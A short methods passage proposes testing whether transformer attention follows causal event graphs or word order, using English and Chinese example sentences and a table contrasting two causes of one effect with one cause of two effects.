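To test whether attention follows causes or order of mention, researchers could use the sentence "The bread toasts because the toaster heats, and the toasting makes an aroma spread". The causal graph links the toasting to both the heating and the aroma, while a chain in order of mention links the heating to the aroma. If attention reflects the causal graph, a Chinese translation that begins with the toaster should give the same links as the English sentence. Researchers would first have to combine the tokens for each event, so that differences in how words are split in the two languages aren't counted as differences between the graphs.

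Testing direction requires a model without a mask, such as XLM-R, and stories with more than one cause or effect:

| Sentence | Event graph | Omar's smile and Mei's wave |
|---|---|---|
| **"Lina laughed, because Omar smiled and Mei waved"** | Two causes of one effect | Independent until Lina's laugh is held fixed |
| **"Lina laughed, so Omar smiled and Mei waved"** | One cause of two effects | Dependent until Lina's laugh is held fixed |

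The two sentences differ by one word, but the method should find opposite patterns of independence. It should find the same two patterns in Chinese, including in a translation of the first sentence that moves the causes to the front. Softmax never gives an allowed token a weight of exactly zero, so the correlations in $AA^\top$ never reach zero. Researchers would therefore need to set the threshold for independence in advance and use the same one in both languages.
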